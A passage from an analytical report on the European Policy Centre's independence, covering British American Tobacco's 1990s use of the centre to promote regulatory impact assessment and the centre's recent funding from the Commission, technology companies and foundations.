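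The number of interviews is uncertain. The 2010 article gives 16, but Smith, Fooks and colleagues (2015) report in *Corporate coalitions and policymaking in the European Union* that they approached 16 people and three declined. The discrepancy matters little because the argument is based mostly on the documents.

BAT wanted to prevent bans on tobacco advertising and on smoking in public places. By 1995 its managers believed that legally requiring regulators to assess risks before regulating would help, if the rules set the standard of proof high enough. A consultancy, Charles Barker, advised the company to work through a "front" organisation and to enlist other big companies. In February 1996 the law firm Covington & Burling suggested building on the Commission's weak existing system for assessing how new laws affect business. BAT turned to the EPC, whose reputation for independence would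 make the campaign more credible.

The EPC formed a Risk Assessment Forum for BAT and its allies in 1996 and helped recruit more companies. Bayer, Coca-Cola, Shell, Tesco and others joined it or took part in its events. BAT's solicitor, Stuart Chalfen, told other companies that the reforms would fundamentally protect European industry against its regulators. An EPC paper from 1996, which Crossick co-wrote for a policy audience, presented cost-benefit analysis as a technical management tool and barely mentioned risk.

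EU governments were then renegotiating the treaties. The EPC and UNICE, the European employers' federation, each sent them a submission calling for cost-benefit analysis to become legally binding. The Treaty of Amsterdam, which governments signed in October 1997, included a protocol telling the Commission to consult widely and to minimise burdens on businesses and others. An internal BAT document called this an "important victory".

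The campaign then turned to how officials would interpret the protocol. The EPC and another consultancy, the Weinberg Group, asked a British minister to support a conference on risk during the UK's Council presidency. The conference took place in April 1998 with the presidency's official backing. Smith and colleagues show that BAT paid for it and helped choose the speakers, while the formal materials made little or no mention of the company. David Byrne, who became health commissioner the following year, told the researchers he would find it "shocking" if the EPC had been advocating for the tobacco industry.

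The secrecy was only partial, because a paper the EPC produced in 2001 for a Commission pilot study on business impact assessment acknowledged that BAT's head of science and regulation had chaired the steering group of the EPC's risk forum. The forum was closed to the NGOs among the EPC's members. Two people involved in the campaign told the researchers that pressure to admit other members led the forum to leave the EPC in 2007 and become a separate organisation. A broad membership is therefore a weak safeguard if the centre lets some members run a project and excludes the others from it.

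This case comes much closer to showing an effect than anything on record for the EPC's work on AI. Two Commission officials traced the Commission's interest in impact assessment directly to the EPC, and Crossick said the EPC's interest had come from Chalfen. But the British government tabled the protocol, which mentions neither impact assessment nor cost-benefit analysis, and the researchers could not establish whether the British would have proposed similar wording anyway. UNICE had supported cost-benefit analysis since 1995, before the EPC's campaign began, and Renda of CEPS traced the reforms in 2006 to concern about creeping regulation and poor economic performance.

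Smith and colleagues concluded in 2010 that BAT and other large companies had "fundamentally altered" EU policymaking. In 2015 they accepted that the EU's economic priorities might have produced a similar system without BAT. The later judgement fits the evidence better. The archive contains only material released through litigation, with far less from 2000 onwards, and BAT's managers had an obvious motive to exaggerate their success to colleagues. The researchers acknowledge that they write from a public health perspective and that the papers reveal more about BAT's interests than about those of the other companies.

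Hans Martens, then the EPC's chief executive, responded when the study came out in January 2010. Tobacco Tactics' *European Policy Centre*, a page on a University of Bath website about the tobacco industry, quotes him as telling the news site EUobserver that BAT was a member but "not very active", and that no member received special favours. That may well have been true in 2010, three years after the risk forum had left. But his statement does not rebut the findings about the late 1990s, when the EPC ran a forum on behalf of BAT and its allies, and he did not use it to dispute any of the documents.

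A tobacco company promoted impact assessment as a way to slow down regulation, but the procedure can also slow down deregulation. Its more recent defenders include the critics who faulted the Digital Omnibus for lacking a proper impact assessment.

The BAT papers contain dated advice, decisions and letters, so a reader can see that the consultants recommended a front organisation before BAT approached the EPC, and can compare what Chalfen told companies with what the EPC told policymakers. If the Commission had published its meetings in 1997, the log might have listed the EPC under "better legislation" without mentioning BAT. For the Apple events, the equivalent evidence would be correspondence about the fee, the subject and the speakers. SOMO cites a leaked Google memo from the dispute over the EU's platform laws, which set out a plan to mobilise think tanks and academics as allies, but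 SOMO's account of the memo mentions neither Apple nor the EPC.

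## What the accounts show about funding and independence

The EPC took in €5,822,087 in 2025 and ended the year with a surplus of €14,845. Support for its programmes, events and publications brought in €3,332,422 (57%) and membership fees €986,031 (17%). The EU paid an operating grant of €290,000 (5%) under its Citizens, Equality, Rights and Values programme (CERV), which supports civil society. Other grants made up the remaining 21% or so. The EPC names three of them: €436,135 from Stiftung Mercator, a German foundation, €400,000 from the King Baudouin Foundation in Belgium, and €290,000 from the Norwegian energy company Equinor.

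The conditions on the money matter as much as its origin. Project funding pays for a particular study, event or programme, whereas an organisation may spend core funding as it chooses. About 65% of the EPC's income in 2025 was project funding, including the Mercator grant, which paid for a joint programme called Connecting Europe. The fees and the operating grant, about 22% of income, were core funding. The EPC does not state the conditions on the King Baudouin and Equinor money, but even if there were none, core funding would be only about a third of the total. The centre's equity of €1.7 million equals roughly three and a half months' income, so it cannot operate for long without new projects.

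### Who pays for the projects

The European Policy Centre's *Contributions to projects above 3000 € in 2024* lists exact amounts for 36 contributors. The European Commission contributed the most, €2,189,984, for projects under its research, development and foreign policy programmes. That was about 38% of the EPC's income for the year and 63% of the listed total.

The Vodafone Institute, the telecoms company's think tank, came second with €211,500. Johnson & Johnson gave €85,000. Apple, Intel and China's mission to the EU gave €50,000 each, and the American mission gave €26,577. The Vodafone Institute, Apple and Intel together supplied between 5% and 6% of the centre's income.

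Apple's €50,000 was less than 1% of the EPC's income. It was also a small sum for Apple, which spends about €7 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, according to *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025). The EPC would survive without the money, but a particular event or paper could still depend on a contribution of that size.

The list does not link payments to projects. Google supported the project behind *Going beyond the AI Act*, which the EPC published in June 2024, but it is not among the 36 contributors listed for that year. Google may have paid in 2023, or the EPC may have counted the money as part of a membership fee. Either would be legitimate, but the list alone does not show that Google supported the work.

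### Technology companies as members

Membership fees are separate from these contributions. In May 2025 the European Policy Centre's *Members* page listed nine "platinum" members, including Amazon, Apple, Google and the Vodafone Institute. Facebook (now Meta), Huawei and TikTok were ordinary corporate members. Microsoft was the only one of the five largest American technology companies not listed.

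The EPC publishes its total income from membership fees but not what each member pays. With more than 350 members, the average fee is below €2,900, though a company with platinum membership presumably pays far more than a patients' association. CEPS, which does publish its prices, charges companies €15,000 a year, or €30,000 for premium membership, and civil society organisations €500.

The EPC's members also include critics of corporate lobbying. Its *Members* page still listed Transparency International EU, Amnesty International and the Internet Society in June 2026.

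In October 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported which think tanks take money from all five American companies. According to MacRumors' *Apple Now Spends Over $8 Million Lobbying the EU Annually* and Bursa's *Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation*, the four they named were Bruegel, CEPS, CERRE and the Centre for European Reform. The EPC was not named, which is consistent with its own membership list, where four of the five companies appear. CEPS's 2025 list has all five, plus TikTok. On this measure, the EPC is slightly less exposed to the largest technology companies than the two think tanks it most resembles, but only by one company.

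### Three funding models

Blum describes three ways of funding a Brussels think tank. The EPC and CEPS rely heavily on the EU institutions, often for specific projects. Bruegel gets most of its money from regular member contributions. Each member pays a fixed fee that depends on whether it is a government, a company or another institution, and the money is not tied to projects. A third group depends on one or two donors. For example, the Hungarian state provides all the funding for MCC Brussels, the local branch of a network of colleges close to Viktor Orbán's former government.

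| | EPC | CEPS | Bruegel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | €5.7 million | €6.2 million | €7.8 million |
| Share from members | 17% | 13.5% | 70% |
| Large US technology companies among funders | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Funders counted by Blum | 31 | 42 | 60 |
| Types of funder | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Diversity score | 0.754 | 0.722 | 1 |

CEPS depends on EU money about as much as the EPC does. In the text of its annual report, CEPS puts the share at just over 40% of net income, but the research grants, tenders from the Commission and other institutions, and contracts with Parliament in its chart add up to about 46%. For the EPC, the Commission's project money and the operating grant together came to roughly 43% in 2024. The two organisations' shares are only roughly comparable because CEPS leaves out money it passes on to project partners.

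No member of CEPS may provide more than 2.5% of CEPS's annual income, or about €155,000 on Blum's budget figure. The EPC does not mention such a safeguard in its own account of its funding. The Vodafone Institute's project contribution alone was 3.7% of the EPC's income in 2024, which would have exceeded CEPS's limit.

Blum also scores 20 think tanks from 0 to 1 on the diversity of their funding. The score averages two numbers, how many funders a think tank has and how many types of funder, such as companies, foundations or governments. Each number is first scaled so that the lowest in the sample is 0 and the highest is 1. Bruegel has the most funders, 60, and ties for the most types, five, so it scores 1.

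The EPC has 31 funders, which gives a score of (31 − 1)/(60 − 1), or about 0.508. It has all five types of funder, which gives 1. Its average is 0.754. CEPS has 42 funders, which gives 0.695, but only four types, which gives (4 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.75. Its average is 0.722. An extra type of funder raises the average about as much as 15 extra funders, and the EPC ranks above CEPS only because it has one more type.

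Blum's score does not depend on how much each funder gives. Suppose two think tanks each had 31 funders of five types. In the first, every funder gives an equal share, about 3% of the money. In the second, one funder gives 97% and the other 30 share the rest. Both would score 0.754, though the second would be almost wholly dependent on a single source. The EPC is nowhere near that extreme, but one institution provides about two-fifths of its income, and its score does not reflect this. Blum's ranking is a reasonable way to pick out think tanks with a single patron, such as MCC Brussels, which scores 0, but a poor way to compare the EPC with CEPS.

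### How much American money there is

In October 2025 the Dutch investigative outlet Follow the Money published the best-known estimate of American funding. Its podcast summary, *The hidden U.S. influence on Europe’s policymaking*, puts the American share of funding for Brussels' most influential think tanks at a third. The Good Lobby (2025), which campaigns for accountable lobbying, gives the underlying figures as at least €115 million out of about €350 million. It adds that Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than €7 million on leading think tanks in 2023.

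Six months later Blum estimated American funding at only about €4 million a year. The two totals differ mainly because they cover different think tanks. The Follow the Money total includes large American organisations such as the Atlantic Council, the Brookings Institution and the World Resources Institute, which get around half or more of their budgets from American donors. Blum left out purely American organisations and covered 21 think tanks that deal mainly with European issues. He also excluded institutes he judged to be acting for private interests and counted only contributions he could confirm, so his total is a minimum. The figures are also for different years, 2023 and 2024.

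The larger number better reflects how much American money supports policy research aimed at Brussels, but Blum's is closer for the EPC. Apple, Intel, Johnson & Johnson and the American mission gave its projects about €212,000 in 2024, less than 4% of its income. Fees from American members would raise the share, but only to about a fifth even if all membership income were American. Technology companies are still prominent within Blum's smaller total. He finds that Google is the largest private donor to the think tanks in his sample, giving about €1 million a year, at least as much as all French public and private funders combined.

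### How money could steer research

Blum argues that funding has a "framing effect". Researchers often choose their own topics and then look for a sponsor, but topics that attract sponsors get studied more often, so across the field some questions receive many studies and others none. This can happen without anyone interfering with a paper, and few critics argue that companies buy conclusions outright.

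The EPC is open to this effect because so much of its income is for projects. In 2024, for example, it ran a task force on quantum technologies and published a commentary on how Europe could prepare for them. Quantum Delta NL, a Dutch foundation that promotes the quantum industry, contributed €43,000 to its projects that year. The subject deserved attention anyway, and the EPC may have chosen it before receiving the money. But a subject with no industry behind it, such as how companies use data from connected devices to train AI, would have to compete for the smaller amount of core funding.

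Membership may also give funders a chance to make their views heard. The EPC describes its membership as a way to "help shape its input into the issues dominating the EU's agenda", and it holds an annual meeting for corporate members. CEPS is more explicit, offering members direct formal and informal contact with EU decision-makers and listing input on its research priorities among the benefits. A premium corporate member gets four briefings a year and a speaking place at CEPS's main conference, while an institutional member gets one briefing and no speaking place. CEPS's low fee for civil society makes it easier for small groups to join, but not on equal terms with a company that can pay €30,000.

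Campaigners have complained for years that outsiders cannot see these ties. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Big Tech Lobbying* (2020) argued that secrecy lets a company present its interests as the view of independent experts. The groups compared companies' and think tanks' entries in the Transparency Register and found that they often did not match. Microsoft, for example, declared membership of the European Centre for International Political Economy, which declared no members at all, but companies were more often at fault than think tanks. Google refused to publish a list of the European think tanks it supported, although it published such lists in the United States.

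### The think tanks' replies

Disclosure is the EPC's most straightforward defence. It says it was the first major think tank on EU affairs in Brussels to join the Commission's register, and an outside firm audits its accounts. It gives exact figures for project contributions, which are more informative than the ranges some other think tanks use. Friends of Europe's *List of partners in 2025* (2026), for instance, puts both Google and China's mission between €101,000 and €250,000. The Centre for European Reform's *Corporate members* page also uses ranges and mentions two anonymous donors. Bruegel discloses more than the EPC because it publishes the amount each donor gives. The EPC could copy Friends of Europe's useful rule of naming the original funder even when the money arrives through an intermediary.

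Think tanks also defend their independence by pointing to the number of their funders. No company on the EPC's 2024 list could close the centre by withdrawing its money, so a threat to do so is less credible. This defence is weaker where many funders want the same thing. Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta compete with one another, but all four have reason to prefer lighter platform rules, so they are not independent checks on each other. The trade unions, NGOs and governments among the EPC's members provide a better balance, if the centre listens to them as closely as to members who pay more.

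Another reply to concerns about funding is that the EPC's analysts write what they think. The EPC states that "none of the financing it receives affects its independence in any way". No organisation could prove so broad a claim, and few would admit that funding influenced them, so the EPC analysts' publications are more useful evidence.

The European Policy Centre (EPC) has a good record of independence from the technology companies among its members. According to its annual report, Torchio wrote in April 2024 about "consent or pay", the practice of making users either accept tracking or pay a fee, and asked in her title whether time was up for large platforms "with malicious intents". In February 2025 Riekeles and his co-authors called for breaking up technology companies, and in November he attacked Meta by name in the Guardian. Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta were all on the EPC's membership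 list in May 2025, and if they were paying for favourable conclusions, they did not get them in these cases.

These publications are strong evidence against the idea that sponsors can veto the EPC's work. They are weaker evidence against the framing effect, because they don't show which studies the centre never began for lack of a sponsor. They are also of little use in judging events, where the sponsor benefits from the people it appears with, as Apple did at its 2021 event. The EPC could easily answer much of the remaining criticism by publishing each corporate member's fee and, for every event or paper, who paid, how much, and who chose the subject and speakers.

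Fabian Zuleeg, the EPC's chief executive, shares some of the critics' concern. The Good Lobby names him among the experts who responded to the Follow the Money investigation by warning that financial dependence can turn into political influence. The example given was that US authorities had written to some European think tanks, which The Good Lobby does not name, warning them not to organise events on gender or diversity. Zuleeg's warning applies equally to the Commission, the EPC's largest funder.

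### The complaint about EU money

Critics on the right make the opposite complaint, that public money makes think tanks too favourable to the EU. In February 2025 MCC Brussels accused the EU of using CERV to support groups "explicitly aligned with the Commission's vision of deeper European integration". MCC Brussels itself depends on one government, but that does not make its point wrong. Blum, who has no sympathy for MCC's agenda, also thinks EU funding may help explain why Brussels think tanks are mostly pro-European.

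SOMO's argument about technology companies also applies to the Commission, which does not need to dictate anything if it gives grants to organisations that already favour integration, as the EPC does. A grant may just help the centre publish more of what it already believes. On digital policy, though, EU money has not made the centre's analysts loyal to the Commission. Riekeles and Ryan criticised the Commission in a year when it was paying the centre an operating grant.

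Many recipients have since lost their operating grants. According to The Good Lobby's *The defunding of EU civil society and think tanks* (2026), the Commission declined to renew €7.8 million in grants, including about €250,000 a year for the EPC, €350,000 for the Jacques Delors Institute and €400,000 for the Robert Schuman Foundation. The Good Lobby suggests that the campaign by MCC and others worked. The timing fits, but Blum offers another cause. After the US government closed its aid agency, organisations that had depended on American money applied to the Commission instead, which increased competition for the grants. Without the Commission's reasons for each refusal, nobody can say how much the campaign contributed.

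The grant was only 5% of the EPC's income but more than a fifth of the money that was clearly core funding. Woodford (2025), the EPC's chief operating officer, wrote in *European values must not come under threat from a 'simpler' MFF* (the MFF is the EU's long-term budget) that the grant supported work on diversity, migration, inclusion and participatory democracy. The loss therefore affects work on AI only indirectly. If the EPC keeps those programmes going, it will have less money for digital research that no sponsor has asked for. The EPC's *Securing Europe's civil space* (2025) had already described funding pressure and growing political hostility towards think tanks and campaign groups.

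Even holding an operating grant has become less attractive. In *When simplification becomes exclusion*, Zuleeg (2026) objected that organisations with such a grant can no longer claim overheads, such as rent and administration, in some projects under Horizon, the EU's research programme. The Commission treats the two payments as potential double funding, even where an organisation can prove that they cover different costs, and it applies the rule to projects already under way. A think tank with research costs of €1.2 million in such projects and an agreed further 25% for overheads would lose €300,000, slightly more than the EPC's whole operating grant for 2025. Zuleeg has an obvious financial interest in the matter, but a funder that changes its terms after work has begun does gain power over the organisations it pays.

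The next long-term budget may not restore the grants. The Commission has proposed merging CERV and its culture programme into a new €8.58 billion programme, AgoraEU, from 2028. Euronews reported in May 2026 that the draft law does not explicitly require operating grants, so a larger budget could still leave think tanks with only project funding.
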